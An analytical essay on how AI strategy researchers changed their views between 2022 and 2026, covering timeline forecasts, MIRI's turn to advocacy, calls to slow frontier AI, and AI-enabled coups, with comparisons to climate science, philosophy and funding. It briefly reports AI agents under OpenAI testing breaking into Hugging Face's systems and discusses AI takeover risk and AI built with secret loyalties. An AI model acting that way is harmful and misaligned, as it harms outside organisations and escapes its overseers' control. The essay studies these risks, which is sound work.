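Measured research productivity depends on the unit of progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why a steady percentage increase should be the benchmark. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 components on a chip is one doubling, as is going from 2 billion to 4 billion, but the second adds a million times as many components. If it takes 18 times as many researchers, productivity measured in components added per researcher has risen more than 50,000-fold.

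OscarD suggested another way to measure longtermist writing, modelled on studies of how disruptive scientific papers are. Michael Park and colleagues published the best-known of these studies in *Nature* in 2023. They counted a paper as disruptive when later work cites it without citing its sources, as if it had replaced them. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both the paper and its sources, and two cite only the sources, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Average scores fell steeply over several decades. Critics reply that missing data may explain part of the fall. A paper looks highly disruptive if its references are missing from the database, because no later work can be recorded as citing its sources, and such gaps are more common among older papers.

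Nobody seems to have made either measurement for AI strategy. Counting the researchers would be easy enough, but the field has no equivalent of chip density. Institutes can count their papers. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at Oxford, for example, reported seven new working papers in a year in an update on its plans for 2022. That count doesn't show whether the papers helped anyone make a decision. Citation scores would also miss much of the field, because many of its ideas appear in forum posts or stay in private documents.

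Counting major insights, as the two stocktakings did, gives numbers too small to support strong conclusions. Suppose the normal rate is five major insights per 100 years of researchers' time, and the latest 100 years of work produced one. A count that low would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. If patient philanthropy counts as new after all, the count becomes two, and a count of two or fewer would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. The dispute between Trammell and Shulman over this one idea would therefore determine whether the decline looked real. Any such count also favors early ideas, because they have had longer to prove important and because a field's founding ideas come only at its start.

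Even a reliable measure of falling productivity would not capture the value of each finding, which depends on how much money or effort it guides. Suppose findings become five times as hard to make while the budgets they guide grow tenfold. Each researcher then makes a fifth as many findings as before, but if a finding's value grows in proportion to the budget it guides, the researcher's work is worth twice as much.

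## Four changes of position and what caused them

When someone changes position, there is often a record of their earlier view and its date, their later view, and the reason they gave for the change. A count of insights can't show those reasons. Four well-documented changes concern when powerful AI will arrive, whether technical research can make it safe in time, whether companies should slow down, and whether somebody might use AI to seize power.

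A position can change because of new facts, new arguments, new incentives or new decision-makers. A new fact is something nobody could have cited before, while a new argument draws a new conclusion from facts people already had. Incentives change when a position becomes more or less advantageous to hold.

### When powerful AI will arrive

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion (very rapid improvement) in 2027. Newspapers later reported that its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had delayed his forecast of humanity's destruction. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers had compared the wrong numbers. The year 2027 had been the most likely single year, but the authors'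 medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were already later.

Those medians did move during 2025. They refer to AI that can match the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland, co-author | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument from benchmark trends. Lifland: the project's own forecasting model |
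| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: slower progress than in the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |

Nobody could have observed in April how fast AI would improve over the summer, but the model's faults were there from the start. An outside critic examined the model and persuaded its makers to drop one of their arguments. Anyone with enough patience could have done the same on the day it came out.

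In April 2026 the dates moved the other way. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four main causes. METR had revised its measure of time horizons, which are the lengths of tasks an AI can complete, measured in human working time. Three new models had continued the fast trend. The forecasters now thought horizons doubled about every four months, rather than every five and a half. And Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years of work to one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

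That last cause, Kokotajlo's impression of one AI system, accounts for roughly a third of his eighteen-month move. Cutting the requirement to a third removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at one doubling every four months. The project's model is more complicated, so this is only a rough estimate.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier, but it changed the method to rely mostly on coding uplift, the factor u by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo put u at 2, assumed that u − 1 doubles every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to u = 20. On these assumptions, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

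Anthropic's staff had estimated their speed-up at 4 in an internal survey that April, and the forecasters derived a doubling time of about three and a half months from such surveys. On those figures, the automated coder would have been log₂(19/3) ≈ 2.7 doublings away, or less than a year. Kokotajlo discounted the figures because employees probably overestimate their speed-up and because colleagues he respected thought the trend was slower.

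The August update also changed the question by assuming that AI would progress as fast as was technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Some forecasters had previously assumed this and others hadn't. Ruling out slowdowns makes a forecast date earlier even if nobody has changed their mind about the technology.

The largest change came in November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and on 5 November they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), and they thought that AI had caused most of the acceleration. If AI caused 80 percent of the extra 0.9, it had sped up progress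 by a factor of about 1.7.

Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called METR's report the biggest source of their new forecast. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. According to the post's subtitle, the explosion would happen in 2027 "after all".

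Their own model had given a speed-up of 1.7 by November a chance of less than 4 percent. A surprise like that should make people trust the model less. Suppose somebody thought beforehand that there was a 10 percent chance the model was badly wrong, and that in that case such a speed-up was 40 percent likely. Seeing it raises the chance that the model is wrong to

0.1 · 0.4 / (0.1 · 0.4 + 0.9 · 0.04) ≈ 53 percent.

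The forecasters looked for the fault and reached no strong conclusions. For one new estimate, they still used the old model but kept only the rare simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

People disagree about whether outsiders could have known sooner. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people should have made most of these revisions months earlier. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that AI was speeding up their work. Mowshowitz also points out, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that six weeks before METR published, Anthropic itself had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that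 Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in mid-July.

The AI Futures Project had already noted in April that some researchers at AI companies expected automated research sooner than it did, but had given this little weight. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, later scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that people inside the companies had forecast more accurately, with company leaders only a little too optimistic, while superforecasters and AI experts had both expected slower progress than occurred.

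So the deciding fact existed before November, but a company held it, and much of the evidence for it is still private. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the public evidence. Data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI show it handling much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and the task length in OpenAI's data grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario had projected. Naam uses almost no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released any in comparable detail.

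The later moves have datable causes, and old arguments played little part in them, even though the return to 2027 looks like saturation, where discarded positions come back. The test for excess movement can't settle whether it is saturation, because the test can't be applied to medians without a variance. The later moves fit the missing-facts reading better than the learning reading, since the elaborate model added little once METR's number was out and a straight line through the same data gave nearly the same year.

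### From technical research to public advocacy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, long specialised in the theory of alignment. In January 2024 it published a new strategy. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the top priority was now public communication and policy change, though MIRI would still support some technical research.

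MIRI gave two reasons for its change of position. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about governments agreeing to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments together suspended frontier research.

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had already explained why he expected alignment to fail. MIRI could have inferred two years earlier that AI development had to slow down. The inference was not difficult. A reader who had hoped for such a turn for a while commented under the EA Forum copy of MIRI's strategy that if alignment can't go faster, AI development has to go slower.

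In 2022, MIRI could not have seen how governments and the public would react to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The same reaction led three forecasters in the eight-week debate to lower their estimates of the risk in 2023. MIRI's hopes were still low, and when hopes are low, small changes can reverse priorities. If technical research falls from a 4 percent chance of success to 2 percent, and a treaty rises from 1 percent to 3 percent, the treaty becomes the better bet. These figures are invented, but MIRI's wording suggests a change of roughly this sort.

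MIRI's leadership also changed. Malo Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, became chief executive, and the newsletter mentions that this coincided with the new strategy. He probably didn't cause the change in strategy, since his predecessor, Nate Soares, stayed on the board, according to MIRI's announcement, and wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence himself.

MIRI learned about the difficulty of alignment largely by trying to solve it, so it would be wrong to credit strategy research with the insight.

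 Two decades of direct work had produced a finding about strategy.

### Whether to slow frontier AI

In December 2022 Katja Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Many people who worried about AI regarded slowing it as hopeless, and she thought they had barely considered it. She listed valuable technologies that societies had held back, such as human cloning and gene drives. She also questioned whether a race forces everyone to hurry, since winning is worth little if the winner's AI is likely to kill the winner too. Her examples had been public for years, so the change she asked for rested on argument rather than new evidence. Bostrom had already favoured a slightly slower pace in 2014.

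Companies faced the different question of whether to stop when their rivals might not. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the promise and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Competition was foreseeable when Anthropic made the promise, but keeping it had since become more of a disadvantage.

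Seven months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. His essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI backed the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. The idea was already circulating. An employees' letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* dates from July, and AI Futures Project published proposals for pacing American companies in August.

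The same beliefs can support dropping a promise to pause and then calling for a slowdown. Suppose a company that stops alone loses 5 units and makes the world safer by 1, because its rivals carry on. If all the companies stop together, each loses 2 and the world becomes safer by 10. The net value is −4 for stopping alone and +8 for stopping together.

The calls grew more urgent in November. Lifland and colleagues wanted an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and helped invent a standard method for training chatbots, gave three public lectures that month. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply when it matters. He puts the chance of an AI takeover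 at about one half if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Late in the month, OpenAI proposed measuring the pace of progress by how its models improve in their first stage of training, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*.

Not everyone who fears an AI takeover was alarmed. Most of them still thought the extreme risks were a few years away, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which also quotes a sceptic who complained that METR's report "is missing too much".

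Insiders had the deciding facts first here as well. METR's researchers were already working inside Anthropic when Amodei published his essay, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), so he could have seen much of the evidence two months before the public did. Anthropic was also preparing to go public. A slowdown that binds every company would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone, and may even benefit a company near the front. His stated reason may well be the real one, but he also had commercial incentives to take the same position.

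The arguments for slowing down had hardly changed since 2022, and it took break-ins and a measured acceleration to win over company leaders. That favours the missing-facts reading. Earlier research may still have helped by producing proposals in advance.

### Using AI to seize power

For years most research on AI risk concerned misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue aims nobody gave them. In 2025 Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups* emphasized a different danger, that a few people could use obedient AI to take over a country. Past coups needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Leaders who could replace them with AI would not face that check. Somebody might also build AI systems with secret loyalties.

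People could recognize this risk without a new event. OpenAI had already promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. The report added an analysis of how someone could use AI to seize power and what might prevent it.

Forethought says that 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme power concentration second among the world's problems and called Forethought's research one of the main influences on the new ranking. The claim of influence appears on a fundraising page and rests on a private remark. 80,000 Hours' career guide names Forethought as the clearest current example of macrostrategy research, which shows that 80,000 Hours values the group's work but not that the coups report changed the ranking. Will MacAskill, one of Forethought's leaders, also co-founded 80,000 Hours, so its staff could have absorbed his views without reading the report.

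Comments on Forethought's page at Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, provide some outside evidence. Ethan Perez, a safety researcher, calls Forethought's work one of the biggest influences on his research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says the coups work seems to have been somewhat influential and that important people at Anthropic and DeepMind think highly of it, though he admits he hasn't engaged with it much.

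A commenter, Serhat, accepts that the coup threats are plausible but asks for evidence of their relative likelihood. That evidence matters for a ranking, because an argument can show that people have neglected a danger without showing that it belongs above pandemics. Serhat also asks what finding would make Forethought conclude that a major part of its agenda was wrong.

If 80,000 Hours changed its ranking because of the report, this is the clearest example among the four cases of strategy research changing a priority. But the saturation reading also predicts that new framings of old arguments will spread among colleagues. Whether the view lasts may show which explanation is right, since a view that people learned from a good argument should outlast the excitement about it.

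### The causes compared

| Change | Could people have known earlier? | Likely cause | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's dates move later, 2025 | Yes for the model's faults, no for the slower progress | New fact and new argument | Learning |
| Its dates move earlier, 2026 | Company insiders could; outsiders had only their claims | New fact | Missing facts |
| MIRI turns to advocacy, 2024 | Yes for the pessimism, no for governments' interest | New fact, perhaps changed people | Missing facts |
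| Grace argues for considering a slowdown, 2022 | Yes | New argument | Learning, weakly |
| Anthropic drops its pledge, February 2026 | Largely | Changed incentive | None |
| Amodei, then Christiano, call for slowing down, autumn 2026 | Insiders could, in part | New fact; for Amodei, perhaps changed incentive | Missing facts |
| AI-enabled coups rise up the agenda, 2025 | Yes | New argument, perhaps changed people | Learning or saturation |

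Anthropic's pledge fits none of the three readings, because all three assume that people change position when their view of the question changes. Better research would not have reduced what Anthropic would lose by pausing alone.

### Hindsight, selection and stated reasons

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once one knows how something turned out, that one could have predicted it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred, and they judged that outcome more likely than people who didn't know.

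Judgments about what people "could have known" are prone to the same error. After METR's report, the claims of Anthropic's staff look like a warning. If METR had found a speed-up of 1.1, the same claims would look like salesmanship, and Kokotajlo's decision to discount them would look prudent. Forecasts made before the event are a better guide. Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 during the year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a large one. So November's result surprised well-informed outsiders, even if they should have given more weight to what insiders said.

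The choice of cases also biases the result. These changes are easy to study because somebody announced, dated and explained them. People who drift from one view to another leave no such record, and neither do those who hear every argument and keep their view, as most sceptics did in the eight-week debate. Saturation would mostly consist of these unrecorded cases, so a collection of memorable changes will understate it. The cases aren't independent either, since METR's report plays a part in both the forecast dates and the November calls for a pause. The coding also can't show how often each cause operates across the field.

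Stated reasons may not be the real ones, even when people are candid. Between 2022 and mid-2024, Lifland's median for AGI fell from 2050 to 2038 and then to 2035, and he writes that he forgets exactly why it fell either time. He suspects the second drop came partly from spending time around people who expected AI sooner. In February 2025, Kokotajlo credited an argument based on benchmarks for moving his date later, then added that it probably convinced him only because events such as a slowdown in one kind of training had already shaped his intuitions.

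Organisations have more to protect than individuals do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would also help others go faster, adding to the danger. Either reason would justify the same redactions, so we can't tell from the decision which one mattered. Few people announce that they changed position because it benefited them or because their colleagues had, so classifying changes by their stated reasons will overcount facts and arguments and undercount incentives and social pressures.

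Comparing people with different interests helps a little in identifying what caused their positions. Christiano called for a slowdown even though he sits on the board of a foundation tied to OpenAI, which would lose sales in one. The evidence he cites is therefore a more believable cause of his position than it would be for someone who stood to gain. Huang opposed a slowdown, but his company sells AI chips, so his opposition is weak evidence about the risk.

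## Two other fields whose main questions stayed open

The changes of position in AI strategy all happened within a few years, too short a time to see how a long disagreement ends. Climate science and philosophy have longer records. In both fields, someone concluded from the lack of progress on a central question that people were unlikely to answer it soon, if ever. Climate scientists have since been able to check that conclusion in their field.

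### How much a doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet

Climate sensitivity is the long-run rise in average global temperature after the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays doubled. In July 1979, nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days to assess how carbon dioxide would affect the climate. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, put the sensitivity near 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way.

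That range, 1.5 to 4.5°C, hardly changed for 40 years. According to Sousounis (2020), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, adopted it in 1990 as the "likely" range, meaning that the true value had at least a 66 percent chance of falling within it. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013. Someone comparing the published ranges that year would have seen one reversal and no progress since 1979.

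Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, offered an explanation. Warming sets off changes that cause more warming. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Let f be the fraction of the total warming that comes from such feedbacks. Without them, a doubling would warm the planet by about 1.2°C, and with them the warming is

ΔT = 1.2 / (1 − f).

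The planet warms by 2.4°C if f is 0.5, by 3.4°C if f is 0.65, and by 6°C if f is 0.8. Each equal increase in f adds more warming than the last, so a modest uncertainty about f produces a long tail of very high temperature estimates. Roe and Baker argued that foreseeable improvements in understanding clouds and other processes would not narrow the range much, and they expected the next IPCC report to give a similar one. They also allowed for feedbacks that vary in strength. A commentary on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, explained that part of the uncertainty might then not come from a lack of knowledge.

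In "Call Off the Quest", a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Myles Allen and Dave Frame advised against tying policy to one threshold concentration of carbon dioxide. If later generations adjust their policies as the warming becomes visible, Allen explained, they probably won't care how sensitive the climate is, because they will already have limited the damage. The case for giving up the search was therefore that it would probably fail and that success wouldn't matter much.

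The first part of Roe and Baker's prediction held for 13 years, including for the IPCC's 2013 range. Then, in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) combined evidence from feedbacks, recent warming and ancient climates. They found that a sensitivity below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three, and that the cooling during the last ice age was strong evidence against one above 4.5°C. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as in 2013.

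Roe and Baker's formula allows research to narrow the uncertainty more than their conclusion suggests. Suppose the best guess for the feedback factor f is 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and research cuts it to 0.1. The probability of a climate sensitivity between 4.5 and 8°C stays at 18 percent, and Roe and Baker stressed how little this kind of probability changes. But the likely range shrinks from 2.2–7.5°C to 2.7–4.7°C. Whether research looks futile therefore depends on whether a decision needs the likely range or the probability of a high sensitivity.

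Sherwood and colleagues also used evidence about the total warming, so they didn't have to estimate every feedback precisely first. They noted that no strand of evidence is conclusive by itself, and that individual scientists generally understand only one or a few strands fully. Their assessment had 25 authors. Suppose there are three strands of evidence, and each is three times as likely if the sensitivity is moderate as if it is very low. Each strand is weak evidence alone, but if the strands are independent, together they favour the moderate value by 27 to 1.

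Longer observations also helped. The Conversation noted in 2019 that carbon dioxide had risen by about 21 percent since the Charney group met and the planet had warmed by about 0.66°C, roughly as expected with a sensitivity of 2.5°C. That comparison ignores other gases and the slow warming of the oceans, but nobody could have made it in 1979.

Later work has lowered the upper end further. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (2024) reran Sherwood and colleagues' method with a better account of how unevenly the planet cooled in the last ice age. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, 2026) used satellite measurements of ice in clouds. As the planet warms, some of that ice becomes liquid water, which makes clouds reflect more sunlight and slows the warming. Climate models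 contain too little cloud ice, so they underestimate this effect. Correcting for it lowered the likely range from 2.6–4.0°C to 2.5–3.7°C and the median from 3.2 to 3.0°C. The correction relies on a relationship across only eight models, and Zhou and colleagues stress that it isn't a direct measurement.

The learning reading fits this history best, although missing facts also played a part. Researchers in 1979 could not have worked out by thought alone what the record of recent warming and the satellite data later showed. But the ice age ended more than ten thousand years ago, and the evidence about it already existed and needed interpreting. As late as 2016, *Lessons on Climate Sensitivity From Past Climate Changes* reported that ancient climates could not rule out the extreme values as confidently as hoped. Four years later, the ice age provided some of the strongest evidence against a high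 sensitivity. The saturation reading fits badly, although the field had returned to an old answer in 2013, which is the main symptom of saturation.

Charney's best guess in 1979 was 3°C, and Zhou and colleagues reached the same median in 2026. The estimate barely moved while the uncertainty fell a great deal, as with the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI. Either the Charney group was lucky or its range was wider than it needed to be.

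The value of the narrower range depends on the decision. It mattered little for deciding whether to cut emissions, because every value in the old range already implied substantial warming. It could matter a lot for choices of degree, such as how high to build a sea wall. If a planner's losses grow with the square of the error in the assumed sensitivity, halving the width of the range removes about three quarters of the expected loss. The second part of the case for giving up has held up better than the first, since planners who can adjust as they go need a precise estimate less than someone who builds a sea wall once.

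### Philosophy's big questions

Philosophers have disagreed about free will, the mind and the basis of morality for much longer. In *Why isn't there more progress in philosophy?*, Chalmers (2015) accepts that philosophy makes progress and asks why philosophers converge on true answers to the big questions less than scientists and mathematicians do.

His main evidence is the PhilPapers survey of 2009, which he ran with David Bourget. About 47 percent of some 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments answered 30 questions. Only one view, that an external world exists and scepticism about it is mistaken, had more than 80 percent support. On 23 questions, the leading view had less than 60 percent. In ethics, 26 percent favoured deontology (duties come first), 24 percent consequentialism (only outcomes count) and 18 percent virtue ethics (character comes first). Two philosophers picked at random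 from those three camps would disagree 66 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent if the camps were the same size.

A single survey shows how much philosophers disagree, but not whether they are moving closer to agreement. The organisers ran a second survey in 2020, but two surveys eleven years apart can't separate philosophers who changed their minds from new arrivals. Chalmers would also like to have surveys from 1809 and 1909, and as a substitute he compares two old lists of problems. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert posed in 1900, and partly solved seven more. None of the questions in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy*, from 1912, has led to universal agreement.

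Chalmers attributes the difference to the premises of philosophical arguments, which opponents can usually deny without giving up much. Arguments defeat the crude versions of a position, and its defenders then develop a refined one. Discarded positions also return on the saturation reading, but here they have been improved.

Peter van Inwagen makes an inference much like the one from churn to diminishing returns. He thinks the lack of progress on philosophy's big questions means that humans can't be far above the level of intelligence needed to answer them. It would be a coincidence if they were exactly at that level, so he concludes they are probably below it. Chalmers replies that humans seem to be just barely at the level needed for an enormous range of scientific and mathematical questions, so philosophical questions could be in that range too. He concludes that nobody knows whether the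 big questions are answerable, and that philosophers should work on the assumption that they are. He also suggests that people might one day build artificial minds able to settle them, which is close to Forethought's reason for leaving some strategy questions to future AI systems.

Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic. He claims in *Philosophical Progress* that philosophers have made progress on all or reasonably many of the big questions, even though they still disagree about them. *Is There Progress in Philosophy?* objects that Stoljar avoids the historical evidence, and that some controversies about the mind are essentially unchanged since the 17th century.

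A funder doesn't need to settle that dispute, because research can be worth funding even if it doesn't produce agreement on the big questions. Chalmers says that philosophers often agree on smaller claims, including claims that one view follows from another. Bostrom's arithmetic on when to launch superintelligence gives results of this kind. Two funders who will never agree on whether future generations count can each work out what their own view implies about a pause. If that changes either funder's choice, the research was valuable, even though a survey would still show the same disagreement.

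The list of philosophy's big questions is also biased towards unsolved ones. Physics, psychology and logic became separate fields as people found reliable ways to answer their questions, which left philosophers with the questions that lacked such methods. Chalmers thinks this only partly explains why the big questions stay open, since the relation between mind and body remained unsolved after psychology separated. AI strategy also loses questions as they are answered. In 2022 forecasters were still debating when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which events have since settled. Anyone who judges the field by its current open questions will miss the ones that events or research have removed.

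### Where AI strategy differs

Climate scientists knew almost from the start that adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere would warm the planet. The Charney group looked for any overlooked process that could make the warming negligible or reverse it, and found none. The open question was how large the warming would be, so governments had good reason to start cutting emissions before they knew the answer. In AI strategy, people disagree about whether a pause in development would help at all, and there is no equally safe first step to take while the research continues.

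The answers to AI strategy questions can also change over time. Climate sensitivity isn't constant either. Eisenman and Armour (2024), in *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse*, warmed and cooled a climate model and found that it became more sensitive when it warmed, and also when it cooled by more than 2°C. But they could calculate how the sensitivity changed and use that to interpret the ancient evidence better. Whether a pause would help depends on which companies are ahead and what governments will accept, and nobody has a comparable model of those. The 27-to-1 calculation works only if all three strands of evidence are about the same quantity, whereas three studies of a pause from 2023, 2024 and 2026 may describe three different situations.

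Companies and governments react to strategy research, whereas clouds don't react to research on clouds. Suppose strategists publish a convincing case that one country would secretly break an agreement to pause. Other countries may then insist on inspections, which could make cheating too difficult and the original finding false. Or they may refuse to sign, and nobody will learn whether it was true. Climate scientists avoided most of this problem by narrowing the question. The Charney group asked what would happen if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule, and left the prediction of fuel use to others. The AI Futures Project did something similar in August 2026 when it forecast AI progress on the assumption that governments wouldn't slow it down. This approach works for forecasting the technology but less well for judging a pause, because most of that question is how people would respond.

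Research may also take too long to inform a decision. Climate scientists took 42 years to halve the width of the Charney range, and nearly all of the improvement came at the end. A funder in 1979 who had to choose within 15 years would have seen no narrowing. Fifteen years is the upper end of Forethought's guess at how long human strategy research has before AI greatly outproduces it. Allen and Frame's advice to adjust as the signal emerges doesn't fully solve this, because the signal may come too late. The foreword to the Charney report warned that the oceans would delay visible warming, so waiting to see "may mean waiting until it is too late". AI might pose the same problem, since the clearest warning could be a system that is already dangerous.

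Evidence about AI arrives much faster than evidence about the climate. METR's measurement at Anthropic changed the AI Futures Project's forecast within five days, and new models appear every few months. The forty years without narrowing in the climate case are therefore a poor guide to how long questions about the technology will stay open. No similar evidence arrives on the moral questions. Because philosophers face no deadline, Chalmers can recommend that they keep working as if the answers were within reach. But a government deciding whether to pause AI has to give future generations some weight, even if that weight is zero, whether or not philosophers ever agree on how much they count.

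## How to divide money between strategy research and direct work

Funders already divide their money between strategy research and direct work, even if nobody ever chose the proportions. Strategy research gets a tiny share.

### The present division

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and the Global Priorities Institute has closed since. On the donation site Manifund, Kokotajlo calls Forethought a spiritual successor to the Future of Humanity Institute and to Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million for about 16 if donors fund an expansion. Both plans cost about $320,000 per person, but the budget doesn't show whether the added researchers would find out as much as the existing ones.

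Direct work gets far more money than strategy research. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) is by far the largest funder of work on AI risk. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, or about Forethought's baseline annual budget every nine hours.

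Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) adds up what the main funders gave in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
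| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | about 570 | about 1,850 |

Many of these figures are guesses. Some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another, and by 1 November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. The bulletin also doesn't separate technical grants from policy grants. If 50 people do AI strategy full time, in line with 80,000 Hours' "dozens", and each costs as much as a Forethought researcher, the field costs about $16 million a year, a little under 1 percent of the 2026 total.

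The other 99 percent includes some strategy research, because grantmakers also write memos about which dangers to fund work on. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI. If they spent a tenth of their time on strategy, that would be the equivalent of 7.5 people, more than half of Forethought's baseline staff.

The small share doesn't show that funders have estimated the marginal returns to strategy research and found them low. Coefficient Giving endorsed Forethought and recommended it to other donors. But most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Forethought's head said in late 2025 that the group didn't fit Good Ventures' preferences at the time. Forethought was looking for $3.9 million to expand and keep going until June 2027. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*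 says that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, so Forethought's $3.9 million target was under 2 percent of what those donors gave. By comparison, Kairos, an organisation that recruits people into AI safety, raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years.

### What each reading recommends

If the saturation reading is right, a funder should move money from strategy research to direct work, but still has to choose which direct work to fund. If people have heard every argument about a pause and still disagree, funding a campaign for a pause is as risky as it was before. Work that people on both sides want, such as better security at AI companies, would be a safer use of the money.

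Interpreting the churn as learning favours continued funding. It also gives the funder a reason to pay for the slower work of getting findings to decision-makers, since a finding that nobody uses has no value of information.

If the key facts are missing, more essays will add little, and a funder has better uses for the money:

- Monitoring can bring the fact in sooner. METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic did this, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between AI companies, according to Manifund.
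- Contingency plans say in advance what to do if the fact turns out one way or the other.
- Reversible steps do some good now without closing off the alternatives.
- Reserves keep money available for when the answer is clearer.

Waiting is a poor plan for work with long lead times. Political coalitions and systems for monitoring new diseases take years to build, so a funder who expects to need them has to start before the evidence is complete.

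### A sum over the three readings

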